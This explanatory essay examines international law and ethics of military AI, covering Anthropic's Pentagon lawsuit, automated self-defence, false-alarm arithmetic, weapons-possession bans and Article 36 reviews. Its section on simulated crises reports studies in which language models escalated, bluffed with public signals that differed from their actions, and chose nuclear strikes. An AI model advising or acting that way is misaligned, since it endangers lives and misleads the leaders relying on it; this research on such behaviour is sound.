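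None of Anthropic's claims concerned the legality of the war, so the judges had no reason to consider it. But it is troubling that a government can start a war, lawfully or not, and then cite that war as a reason for courts to defer to it when it removes limits a supplier has set on the use of its technology. This links the two bodies of law more directly than any effect on soldiers' behaviour does, although American judges often defer to the military in peacetime too.

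On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the California injunction blocks the broader measures, but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts under the second statute. By June, the fighting in Iran had given way to a ceasefire that the two sides kept testing.

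### Whether a supplier should judge a war

The case for leaving the decision to elected governments is strong. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A government has secret intelligence about an enemy's plans, which may be the only evidence that an attack is imminent. The interests of a company's customers and investors might affect its judgement. If every supplier of fuel, satellites and software could withdraw from a war it thought illegal, a democracy might be unable to defend itself, while an autocracy would compel its companies to cooperate.

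This is a convincing argument against letting a company switch off a system during a battle, but it is less convincing against a company that declines to sell, because the government can still fight with other tools. Similarly, a soldier who refuses to join an unjust war leaves the army free to recruit someone else. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics company that will not send its employees to a war zone without protection is now also a supply-chain risk.

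The argument also assumes that an elected government made the decision to go to war. In February 2026 the president made it alone, without a vote in Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war. Respect for democracy is therefore a weaker reason to defer to his decision.

AI suppliers have little legal incentive to ask whether a war is lawful. Batt warns that Anthropic's employees could face prosecution for war crimes if Claude is used illegally. But they face almost no risk of prosecution for the war itself, because only people who control a state's actions can commit the crime of aggression.

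Even a company that wanted to judge whether a war was legal would often judge badly. Some wars are obviously illegal, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but a claim of self-defence against an imminent attack depends on evidence that a supplier cannot see. One company's refusal would also achieve little, because the Pentagon signed up eight companies partly to avoid depending on any of them, and another could take its place within months.

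A better contract term would forbid the use of a model in new hostilities unless Congress had voted for them, with an exception for repelling an attack already under way. The company would not have to assess Iran's intentions, and elected representatives would keep control. However, Congress can authorise a war that violates the UN Charter, its 2001 authorisation of force is still in use, and the Pentagon would refuse the clause unless the main suppliers all insisted on it. A supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model would have to learn of a breach from the press, though a war is much easier to notice than a badly reviewed target.

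## Automated self-defence and AI advice on using force

The targeting software in the Iran war helped officers fight a war that their president had already decided to start. AI could also affect the decision to go to war. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. In automated self-defence, a system responds with force to an apparent attack without waiting for a new human decision. In decision support, software gives forecasts or recommendations to leaders, who then decide.

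Erskine and Miller expect four complications. Machines would displace human judgement, so a government that counts on its enemy's fear or hesitation might misjudge what happens next. People would trust computer output too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. A government might be unable to explain why it went to war if it relied on an opaque model. AI would also change the institutions that use it, for instance by disrupting chains of command.

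Much of what this section discusses is a forecast. Automatic guns have defended ships against missiles for decades. But Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, know of no AI system that advises leaders on whether to use force, except indirectly through intelligence analysis. Erskine and Miller think more direct use is inevitable, though they concede that their argument is speculative.

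### From detection to response

An automated response has four steps: detection, classification, attribution and the response itself. The right of self-defence in Article 51 depends on each step being correct.

Detection means that sensors register something, such as a flash of heat or a radar track. Article 51 requires an armed attack, though many lawyers accept that an imminent one is enough, so a false alarm gives a state no right to use force. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds and reported one American missile launch, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, but if he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would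 have had minutes to decide how to respond.

The system must then classify what it has detected. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that a mere frontier incident is not one. A patrol boat straying across a border would not normally count as an armed attack, nor would hackers copying a ministry's files. Classification is harder still if the attack has not begun, because radar can measure an aircraft's speed and course but cannot show whether its government has decided to attack. Erskine and Miller cite a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which an autonomous underwater vehicle cannot identify a warning shot as only a warning.

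People also make this kind of mistake. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported a fighter descending towards them. The crew fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Navy investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. Software that acted on the altitude data alone might have held fire, so the case gives little support to the view that a human decision is always safer.

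Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an attack. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the United States had to prove that Iran had laid the mine that damaged an American warship in 1988. Other mines in the area carried Iranian serial numbers, but the court found this evidence inconclusive. Cyber attacks are harder to attribute because attackers route them through computers in other countries. Even a correct trace does not settle whether a state is legally responsible. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) explains that it is not enough that the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct. The link must also be direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding the state responsible, and there is no time to judge this if an automated system strikes back within seconds.

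Finally, the response must be necessary to stop the attack and no more forceful than that requires. A ship's gun that destroys a missile just before impact easily meets both conditions. Bombing the launcher is harder to justify, because the attack may already be over and the government may have time to protest or go to the Security Council. Automatic interception is therefore much easier to justify than an automatic counterattack, even if both rely on the same sensors.

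### One false trigger in 100,000 alerts

Suppose a border-defence system processes 1,000 alerts a day and wrongly responds to one in every 100,000. In a year it handles 365,000 alerts and makes 3.65 mistaken responses on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of a year without any is *e*^−3.65, or about 2.6 per cent.

Real attacks are much rarer. If one comes every 20 years and the system catches it, the system will have responded to about 73 false alarms in the meantime. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm which triggers a response is real, *L* the loss that a response to a real attack prevents, and *M* the cost of a mistaken response. Responding automatically is worthwhile on average only if

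*pL* > (1 − *p*)*M*

With 73 false alarms for each real one, *L* must be more than 73 times *M*. This is plausible for a ship's gun, which wastes some ammunition if it fires at a flock of birds and saves the ship if it fires at a real missile. It is much less plausible for a counterattack, because a mistake may start the war the system is supposed to prevent.

At 1,000 alerts a day, reducing mistaken responses to one a century would require an error rate of one in 36.5 million alerts. Proving that rate is even harder than achieving it. By a standard statistical rule, engineers would need about 110 million realistic alerts without an error, or 300 years of operation, to be 95 per cent confident of it. They could simulate the alerts, but a simulation contains only the kinds of error its designers have thought of, and the Soviet designers had not allowed for those clouds.

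A second sensor that wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100 would reduce mistaken responses to one every 27 years, but only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. In 1983, ground radar could be used to check the satellite warning because radar is not affected by sunlight on clouds, which had caused the false alarm. Another satellite of the same type might have repeated the error.

A similar system on the other side of the border makes the problem worse. When one system fires by mistake, the other detects a real attack and fires back, so the second system's accuracy does not stop the exchange.

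### Responding to an attack that never happened

International law has not settled whether a state acts legally when it sincerely defends itself against an attack that never happened. On a strict reading of Article 51, its response is illegal however convincing the evidence looked. The *Oil Platforms* judgment supports this reading, since the court called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective" and left governments no discretion over it. But the United States had not admitted a mistake in that case, so the court did not have to decide whether a reasonable mistake excuses the use of force.

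Deeks proposes a more lenient test in a policy brief for Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a 2025 report from the ANU. She expects that an AI error in the use of force will usually make the state responsible for a wrongful act, unless the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable or the state has another recognised legal excuse. She says such errors could come from a badly trained system, data that another state has corrupted, or two AI systems interacting in a way nobody intended. She acknowledges that the law on this is undeveloped.

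The *Vincennes* case might have clarified the law, but the International Court of Justice never ruled on it. The United States told the Security Council that the ship had acted in self-defence, and Iran sued at the court in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, when the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

A machine has no honest beliefs, so Deeks's test has to apply to the people who built the system, tested it and switched it on. It seems fair for the test to excuse a state that took great care and suffered a fault no one could have foreseen. But it should not excuse a state that knew its system would make three or four mistakes a year, because that state accepted that some mistakes would happen, even if it could not predict each one.

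The test also does not settle what the victim may do. Suppose state A's system wrongly registers an attack and sinks one of state B's frigates. If A's mistake made the strike lawful, B might have no right to defend itself. It would be better to treat the mistake as at most an excuse for A, which leaves B's right of self-defence intact. Even then, B may use force only if it is necessary. If A shuts the system down and admits the error within the hour, B has no continuing attack to stop, and a revenge strike would be illegal. A therefore has good reason to maintain an off switch and a direct line to B's government, although B may not believe A's explanation.

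Criminal law gives B little recourse. The crime of aggression requires a leader who meant the state to use force and knew the facts that made it illegal. If the leaders sincerely believed the alarm, or learned of the strike only afterwards, there may be nobody to convict. B's remaining claim is for compensation from A.

### Why the conduct rules permit the mistaken strike

The frigate was a military objective, and no civilians were on board. A's system correctly identified it as a warship and used a weapon that hit nothing else. If the conduct rules applied before the first shot, A complied with them. The rule on precautions requires planners to verify that a target is military, not that it has attacked them.

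The conduct rules cover the shooting down of Flight 655, because an airliner is a civilian object and the crew of the *Vincennes* had a duty to check what it was. Those rules would not have prohibited shooting down an Iranian fighter on a routine flight, because whether the fighter was attacking matters only under the law on resort to force.

Better conduct rules would not close this gap. The ICRC's proposal to allow only targets that are military by nature would protect civilians from many errors, but it would still allow mistaken attacks on another state's armed forces, which are very likely to start a war. The safeguard against such attacks is a rule on who may authorise a response and on what evidence.

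### Whether a machine has the authority to start a war

The just-war tradition requires a proper authority to make the decision to fight. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, argues that an autonomous weapon cannot meet this requirement. He asks who went to war in an imagined best case for such a weapon, where a state deploys it in peacetime to watch for threats from armed groups. The weapon detects a real and imminent attack, correctly calculates that diplomacy will fail, and kills or captures the attackers with minimal civilian harm. The government finds out while this is happening or later, and cannot stop it.

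A state that authorises an automated system in advance has arguably authorised any war the system starts. International law supports this on the question of responsibility, since a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their instructions. Phillips responds that proper authority also requires a chance to refuse. The society in whose name a war is fought should be able to veto it, and so should the people it is meant to benefit. Kuwaitis, for example, could have objected to the Gulf War of 1991, and their objection would have been evidence that the war was unjust. When a machine starts a war, the war has begun before anyone can veto it.

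This argument is convincing against a system that chooses its own enemies. It is weaker against one with a narrow order, such as destroying any missile heading for the capital. Voters and legislators can debate that order for months beforehand, which gives them a better chance to object than they would have in a crisis. Their approval covers less of what the machine does if the order leaves more decisions to it. Congress's open-ended 2001 authorisation of force raises a similar problem with human decision-makers.

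Phillips also considers dropping the authority requirement but leaves the question open. If a machine applied the other principles of just war perfectly, its lack of authority might not matter, and he finds it hard to imagine a competent machine starting the Iraq War. He is less persuasive when he rejects Heather Roff's argument about proportionality and arms races. He expects careful oversight because the states able to build these weapons are mostly large, stable democracies. Russia's investment in autonomous drones makes that expectation hard to rely on now, and the 2026 attack on Iran shows that a large democracy can also go to war without a vote.

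### What AI advice does to political judgement

Phillips's objection does not apply when AI only advises a leader, because the leader keeps the authority to decide. But the advice may change what the leader decides. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) opened *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* with the warning "one bad algorithm and you're at war". According to the journal's summary of the article, they also thought algorithms could make decisions on force more accurate. They urged states to take precautions when developing and deploying such tools.

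An AI model may put the chance of an attack this week at 60 per cent, but no treaty states how likely an attack must be before it counts as imminent. Someone has to choose a threshold, and a leader may then treat a forecast above it as legal permission. In her brief for the ANU report, Erskine calls this the risk of "predicted permissibility". She also warns that leaders may feel less responsible for a war that a machine recommended.

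Neil Renic, who teaches military ethics, makes a broader criticism in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026). He examines two principles that seem well suited to calculation: a state should not fight without a reasonable prospect of success, and it should avoid limited strikes likely to escalate into war. He admits that people have a terrible record on both. In 2022, for example, Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. But he doubts that AI would do much better, because morale and luck are hard to measure and "success" means something different in every war. For Ukraine, it could mean recovering Crimea or merely surviving as an independent state.

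Renic worries most that leaders will stop asking the right questions. In Vietnam, American officials counted enemy dead and neglected the country's history and culture. In Libya in 2011, software would probably have correctly predicted a quick NATO victory but provided no useful information about the state's collapse afterwards. He adds that systems that present options for action can strengthen people's bias towards doing something, the same bias that leads goalkeepers to dive for a penalty when staying still might be better.

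The philosopher Karina Vold argues in the ANU report that software which supports people without replacing them can improve memory, planning and reasoning. In later work, summarised by Erskine and Miller, she suggests that AI could help commanders narrow their options, picture a situation more clearly and cope with exhaustion. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, also writing in the ANU report, think AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis recognise that an opponent is acting out of fear, and that their own moves may have caused that fear. Vold wants regulators to monitor such tools continuously, because people who come to depend on them may think less well without them. She does not claim that the benefits outweigh the risks.

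Renic's examples do not show that AI makes judgement worse, since officials made those mistakes without it. An AI tool could have helped officials decide about Libya if someone had asked it about the ten years after victory. But the benefits Vold describes would not necessarily make war less likely. A well-rested commander's short list of excellent military options may still leave out the option of not attacking. Vold's case is strongest for tools that add an explanation or an objection, and weakest for tools that rank ways to strike.

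The difficulty of testing forecasts about war also supports Renic's argument. Between 2019 and 2021 a US special forces unit and its contractors developed a model that forecast insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, reportedly with 70 per cent accuracy. They could check its forecasts because attacks were frequent. Decisions to start a war are rare, and Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, point out that nobody can establish afterwards what would have happened otherwise. If a government strikes first because software predicted an invasion, the invasion never comes, so nobody can tell whether the prediction was right. An invasion that the software failed to predict is an obvious error, and developers who learn only from visible errors will tend to make such systems too quick to warn.

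The opacity of AI models adds to this problem. Britain's inquiry into the 2003 Iraq War could examine minutes, memos and intelligence assessments. An inquiry into a war that a model had recommended might find the recommendation but no usable explanation for it. Different models may also give conflicting recommendations. The American intelligence community has 18 organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect many of them to build their own systems. Disagreement between those systems could be healthy if leaders saw it, but officials might combine the outputs into one number before briefing the president.

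Assaad and Williams describe a hypothetical system in which one group of models looks for signs of attack and sends its threat assessment both to the leader and to a second group of models, which recommends responses. An early error would appear in both the assessment and the recommendations, and the leader could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

### Language models in simulated crises

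In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight fictional countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose among 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The team ran the simulations with five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyber attack.

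All five models escalated to some extent, even from the neutral start, and the countries they controlled tended to build up arms. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a nuclear strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now several generations old, and few people would give a version without that training any role in government.

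Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal could differ from the action, so a model could bluff. Some actions accidentally escalated further than the model had chosen.

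At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

These results are weak evidence of how often AI would start a real nuclear war. Twenty-one games are a small sample, and the models' only information about each crisis came from the researchers. Nobody could die, and no allies, voters or generals could object. The models may also have imitated the many novels, films and strategy texts in their training data in which a crisis ends in nuclear war. The game offered a ladder of escalation and rewarded winning, which encourages players to escalate. People playing the same game might have escalated too, and Payne's headline figure has no human comparison group.

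*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared AI models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on many choices, but the models were more aggressive in some respects, and their answers changed with the instructions. Assaad and Williams cite a 2020 wargame by Yuna Wong and colleagues in which AI systems were poor at understanding human signals of deterrence, which made escalation more likely. The wargame is weaker evidence because its human players had to imagine how the machines would behave.

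The most useful finding is how much a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. A government could measure a model's average aggression and correct for it, but it cannot easily correct for advice that depends on details of the question. Real crises have deadlines, and an official who types "we have one hour" may receive a different recommendation from a colleague who does not. This is a reason to test advisory systems on many versions of the same crisis before any leader relies on them, even if a model is never allowed to make the decision.

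### Proposals for governments

The researchers in the ANU project wrote their recommendations for Australia, but most would suit any government. They disagree about whether to let machines decide to use force. Jenny Davis, a sociologist, would prohibit this and have experienced officers and intelligence specialists, rather than technicians, make the decisions. Deeks would allow some delegation if leaders set clear legal limits and the machine is more accurate than people. She reasons that an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.

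Accuracy per alert is an incomplete test of an automated system, because total mistakes also depend on how widely the system is used. Suppose a machine makes a tenth as many errors per alert as an officer, but the armed forces replace one officer with machines at a hundred posts. If each post gets as many alerts as the officer did, the machines will make ten times as many mistakes in total. Governments should limit the expected number of mistakes across the whole force.

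Deeks's other proposals are more practical. Contracts should let the defence ministry inspect a system's training data and known weaknesses, because the ministry would need this information to show that a later mistake was reasonable. Allies should test their systems against one another as opponents as well as partners, because dangerous interactions may appear only when the systems are opposed. Benjamin Zala, who studies nuclear strategy, would restrict how governments respond to AI-assisted warnings. They could, for instance, take evasive manoeuvres, which do little harm if the alarm is false. Renic recommends leaving leaders time to deliberate, and running experiments to find out how much time pressure makes people stop questioning a system.

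Governments have hardly begun to negotiate on automated self-defence or AI advice on using force. The American-led political declaration on military AI, which 51 countries had signed by November 2023, covers weapons and ties legal reviews to international humanitarian law. The "Blueprint for Action", which 61 countries supported in Seoul in 2024, mentions the UN Charter and the danger of a lower threshold for conflict, but it is not binding. Müller and colleagues note that neither text distinguishes AI that advises on starting a war from AI used within one.

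Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Britain, France and the United States pledged in 2022 to keep human control over decisions to use them, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024. The pledge limits how a nuclear war may start and applies equally to rivals. However, outsiders cannot verify it, and a president who approved an AI recommendation within minutes without understanding it would still comply.

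States could extend this pledge to conventional counterattacks while still allowing automatic interception. In peacetime, a person would have to approve any strike on another state's territory or forces, after checking the alarm against a source that does not share the first sensor's weaknesses. This would slow the response somewhat, and a state that expects to lose its missiles in the first minutes of a war may refuse the delay. Moving or hiding those missiles would make the delay safer and reduce the damage from a real attack.

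## Rules on developing weapons before any war

Years before an automated defence system receives a real alarm, engineers determine how it will behave. Limits on going to war and rules on conduct in war barely cover this period. A third kind of rule covers preparation for war by limiting which weapons a state may develop, make and keep in peacetime. The best-tested examples concern chemical and biological weapons.

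### Why the 1925 ban left stockpiles alone

The Geneva Protocol came out of a conference on the arms trade. The American delegation proposed a ban on exporting poison gas for use in war. States without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them at the mercy of states that had one, so the delegates settled for a promise not to use gas. They extended the promise to bacteriological weapons at Poland's suggestion.

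Enforcing a ban on possessing gas, unlike a ban on using it, would have required peacetime inspections of ordinary factories, because industry also uses chlorine and phosgene. Governments that had reserved the right to retaliate with gas also needed to keep some, so the ban on use depended partly on stockpiles as a deterrent.

This gave little protection to countries without gas. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and used mustard gas against Iranian troops from 1983, followed by nerve agents. Both countries had joined the protocol. UN investigators confirmed the use of gas in 1984, but the Security Council imposed no penalty. Iraq had broken no rule by stockpiling gas before it used any, and foreign companies had often sold it ingredients and equipment legally.

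### The two bans on possession

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969. Scientists had argued that these weapons added little to nuclear deterrence, because germs act slowly and may infect the attacker's own side. They had also argued that a cheap means of mass killing would mainly help weaker countries. Britain had already proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) followed in 1972. Its parties may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. For example, a laboratory may keep enough anthrax to test a vaccine, but not enough to fill bombs. The central article does not mention using these weapons, though the parties confirmed in 1996 that the ban covers their use.

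The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the treaty and then expanded its secret programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed infected meat, and other governments could not prove otherwise. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, after defectors had described it. Negotiators later spent six years on a system of inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001 because it doubted that inspections would catch violators and feared that inspections would expose commercial secrets.

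The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 goes much further. It bans developing, making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and also "any military preparations" to use them. Parties had to declare their stocks and destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who also visit civilian factories. Controls depend on the chemical. A country may hold no more than a tonne of the most dangerous agents, such as sarin, for research, medicine and protection. Companies that make large amounts of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks, have to report it. Other chemicals, such as the chlorine used in swimming pools, are banned only when they are intended for weapons.

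Eight countries together declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia, which had the most, finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. The United States destroyed its last munition in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. This was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire declared category of weapons of mass destruction.

Governments can leave parts of a weapons programme out of their declarations. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after sarin had killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces later dropped chlorine on rebel areas and used sarin again in April 2017. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the government responsible. Russia then vetoed an extension of their mandate, and in 2021 the treaty's members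 suspended Syria's voting rights.

Inspection removed most of Syria's stockpile and produced public evidence about the attacks, although it did not prevent Syria's breaches. The Soviet programme grew for almost two decades while outsiders had little idea of its size.

### What makes a possession ban feasible

Chemical weapons were unusually suitable for such a ban. Inspectors can weigh and sample them. Their military value is limited because wind disperses gas and trained troops have masks and suits. The countries with the largest stockpiles also had nuclear weapons to deter attack. Governments agreed to let foreign inspectors into their chemical plants, which they had refused to do for most of the Cold War.

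The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states accept a ban on it. Inspectors can identify uranium and plutonium, and they have monitored civilian reactors for decades. Yet the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them.

The repeated-game model of wartime restraint can show how value and inspection interact. Keep its payoffs of *R* = 3 for mutual restraint, *P* = 1 for mutual violation and *T* = 5 for violating alone, but suppose a state has to build a secret stockpile first, and inspectors find it in time with probability *d*. Its rival then rearms and both receive 1. Cheating is worth 5(1 − *d*) + *d* on average, which is less than 3 if *d* is above one half. In general, inspection deters cheating if

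*d* > (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

The threshold is the same as in the wartime model, but inspectors can meet it even if the government doubts that it will survive a war. The more useful the weapon, the larger the share of violations they have to catch. If violating while the rival complies is worth 9, perhaps because a disarmed rival cannot retaliate, inspectors have to catch more than three-quarters of violations.

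A possession ban is therefore more useful than a use ban where little restrains governments from going to war. A use ban relies on a government's restraint when it most wants the weapon. If a possession ban has worked, the government has no stock at that point and needs months to make one. The war in Ukraine offers some support for this. Russia had destroyed some 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents before the full-scale invasion, and there has been no large-scale use of nerve agents, though Russia may also have seen little military use for them. However, OPCW laboratories have found riot-control gas, which the treaty forbids in warfare, in samples from Ukrainian trenches, and Washington accuses Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin.

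### Legal reviews of new weapons

No treaty bans the possession of military AI. The closest thing to a general peacetime rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires any party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes the role of this review as gatekeeping.

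Each state reviews its own weapons. A committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander may conduct the review, provided they know enough law, and for AI they will usually need engineers to explain the system. A state that buys a weapon cannot rely on the seller's review. States usually keep the results secret. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 could be identified as conducting reviews in a 2019 count that Buchan cites. Some countries outside the protocol also conduct them, including Israel and the United States.

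American reviews cover only weapons and weapon systems, which could exclude some decision-support software. Buchan thinks the programs Israel used to select targets in Gaza need a review as "means" of warfare, because they directly help an army attack, even though people make the final decisions. Software that only helps a pilot navigate would not need one.

Reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions. In one of Buchan's examples, a driverless vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less reliably in other conditions. The reviewer can tell commanders when to avoid using it. With AI, however, good test results may not last. A system may keep learning after the tests, or an enemy may disguise a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle. If engineers cannot show that a system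 is predictable and secure, the reviewer may have to restrict it heavily or reject it.

States also disagree about what the reviews should test. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, explain that some governments ask whether soldiers could use a weapon in line with distinction, proportionality and precautions. Others, including the United States, do not treat those rules as decisive, because most weapons can be used lawfully or unlawfully and the user is responsible for using them lawfully. The report recommends considering these rules when reviewing autonomous weapons, because designers make part of the targeting judgement long before an attack. No international body supervises the reviews.

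Even a thorough review would not assess whether a weapon makes war more likely. Article 36 covers any rule of international law that binds the state, which on a literal reading includes the UN Charter. But the Charter forbids aggression with any weapon, so it gives a reviewer no reason to prefer one design to another. General international law does not forbid arms races either. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only rules a state has accepted can limit its level of armament.

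An arms race also results from several governments' decisions, whereas a reviewer examines one weapon in its expected use. Buchan notes that Article 36 does not require reviewers to consider a weapon's efficiency, ethics, cost or place in policy, and a weapon's effect on rivals seems to belong under policy. An accurate missile could therefore pass review even if its speed left a neighbouring government only three minutes to decide how to respond.

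### Lubin's case for a law of war preparation

Asaf Lubin, who teaches law at Indiana University, argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025) that international law pays too little attention to the years before a war. Several philosophers and theologians had independently coined the term *jus ante bellum*, which means just preparation for war. Lubin thinks AI makes the gap urgent because programmers build legal and moral judgements into software long before a commander uses it.

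His example is an imaginary drone fleet called Emberstrike. Its developers train it on battles in open country, and the army then sends it to a city, where the drones classify people repairing rooftop aerials as threats. They raise so many alerts that the officers meant to check each one start approving them without proper review. A rule requiring human approval does not help, because the developers' mistakes have already made it impossible to follow.

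Lubin divides war preparation into four categories and finds one peacetime duty in international humanitarian law for each. He considers all four duties too weak or too vague.

| Preparation | Examples | Existing duty | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament | Developing, storing and trading weapons | Article 36 reviews | Few states acknowledge doing them, and it is unclear which non-weapon technologies they cover |
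| Prepositioning | Supplies near a future front, malware in a rival's network | Keeping military sites away from civilians where feasible | Nobody has tested whether it applies to devices planted abroad |
| Intelligence | Lists of targets compiled before a war | "Constant care" to spare civilians | The 1977 text does not mention data protection or cybersecurity |
| Professionalism | Training and rules of engagement | Teaching soldiers IHL in peacetime as well as war | The treaties give little guidance on how |

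The UN Charter does not fill these gaps. Massing ammunition on a border may amount to an illegal threat of force, and planting malware in another country may violate its sovereignty, but lawyers disagree about when either rule is broken. In criminal law, the crime of aggression includes planning and preparation, but the threshold for prosecution is very high. War crimes require a connection to an armed conflict, which a programmer's error in peacetime may lack. International prosecutors have rarely pursued companies, although companies write much of the software.

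Lubin thinks some technologies, perhaps including military AI, may need new treaties, but that interpreting existing rules with preparation in mind will more often be enough. For example, the duty to keep military sites away from civilians could restrict hiding cyber weapons in foreign hospitals' networks.

He is right that many later violations begin in a weapon's design. But he leaves arms-control treaties out of his analysis, noting only that critics consider them ineffective. The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates preparation for war, and it has achieved more than any of the four duties in his table. His proposals also deal mostly with how armies will fight. A corrected Emberstrike that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would satisfy them even if its owner had built it to invade a neighbour.

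### Objections from Wertheimer and Rodin

About a decade earlier, the philosopher Roger Wertheimer had raised a more basic difficulty in *Jus Ante Bellum*. He argues that a principle of war should be one that rival states could accept and international agreements could enforce. Each state has to benefit from the others' compliance. Many proposed rules on preparation fail this test. The philosopher Harry van der Linden, for instance, wants states to balance military spending against needs such as health and education. Wertheimer agrees that they should, but does not think a world court could decide whether a country had got the balance right.

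A rule against endangering peace would also be hard to apply. A country that grows richer can afford a larger army, so its prosperity may endanger peace, and making it poorer may secure peace. Governments usually agree on whether a war is taking place, but not on whether a policy makes one more likely.

Wertheimer criticizes a talk by the British lawyer Steven Haines, who inferred from the just-war requirement of a reasonable prospect of success that states have a duty to prepare adequately for war. But what counts as adequate depends on the enemy's preparations. If every state has to be ready to beat its likely opponents, all of them have a duty to join a permanent arms race, and countries too weak to win are in breach of it. Wertheimer treats the proposal as a joke, but it shows that a law on preparation could end up requiring more weapons.

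Wertheimer leaves open whether any valid principles of this kind exist. The CWC seems to pass his test because rivals accepted it, each gains when the others destroy their gas, and inspectors can check compliance without deciding whose policy endangers peace. His argument is therefore a good reason to prefer narrow rules about particular weapons over a general duty to prepare justly.

David Rodin argued against *jus ante bellum* in *Justice Between Wars* (2021) and preferred *jus inter bellum*, justice between wars. The difference matters because "before war" suggests that a war is coming, while many armies prepare for wars that never happen. According to Lubin, Rodin's subjects include the design and purchase of weapons, military doctrine, the positioning of forces, alliances, and relations between soldiers and civilian governments. Several of these influence whether a war starts, so Rodin's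 version would better address the threshold objection to autonomous weapons. It would also be harder to turn into law, since states are unlikely to let outsiders judge their alliances.

### Why military AI is hard to inspect

Military AI lacks most of the features that made the chemical ban feasible. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked like it from the outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Inspectors have no equivalent measurement for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

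Private companies also lead the development of AI, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. A programmer can copy a model in minutes. The same image-recognition software can find crop disease or tanks, and an update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous the day after an inspection. Training the largest models requires data centres too big to hide, so proposals to ban superintelligence often focus on those centres, but a drone's targeting software can run on a small chip.

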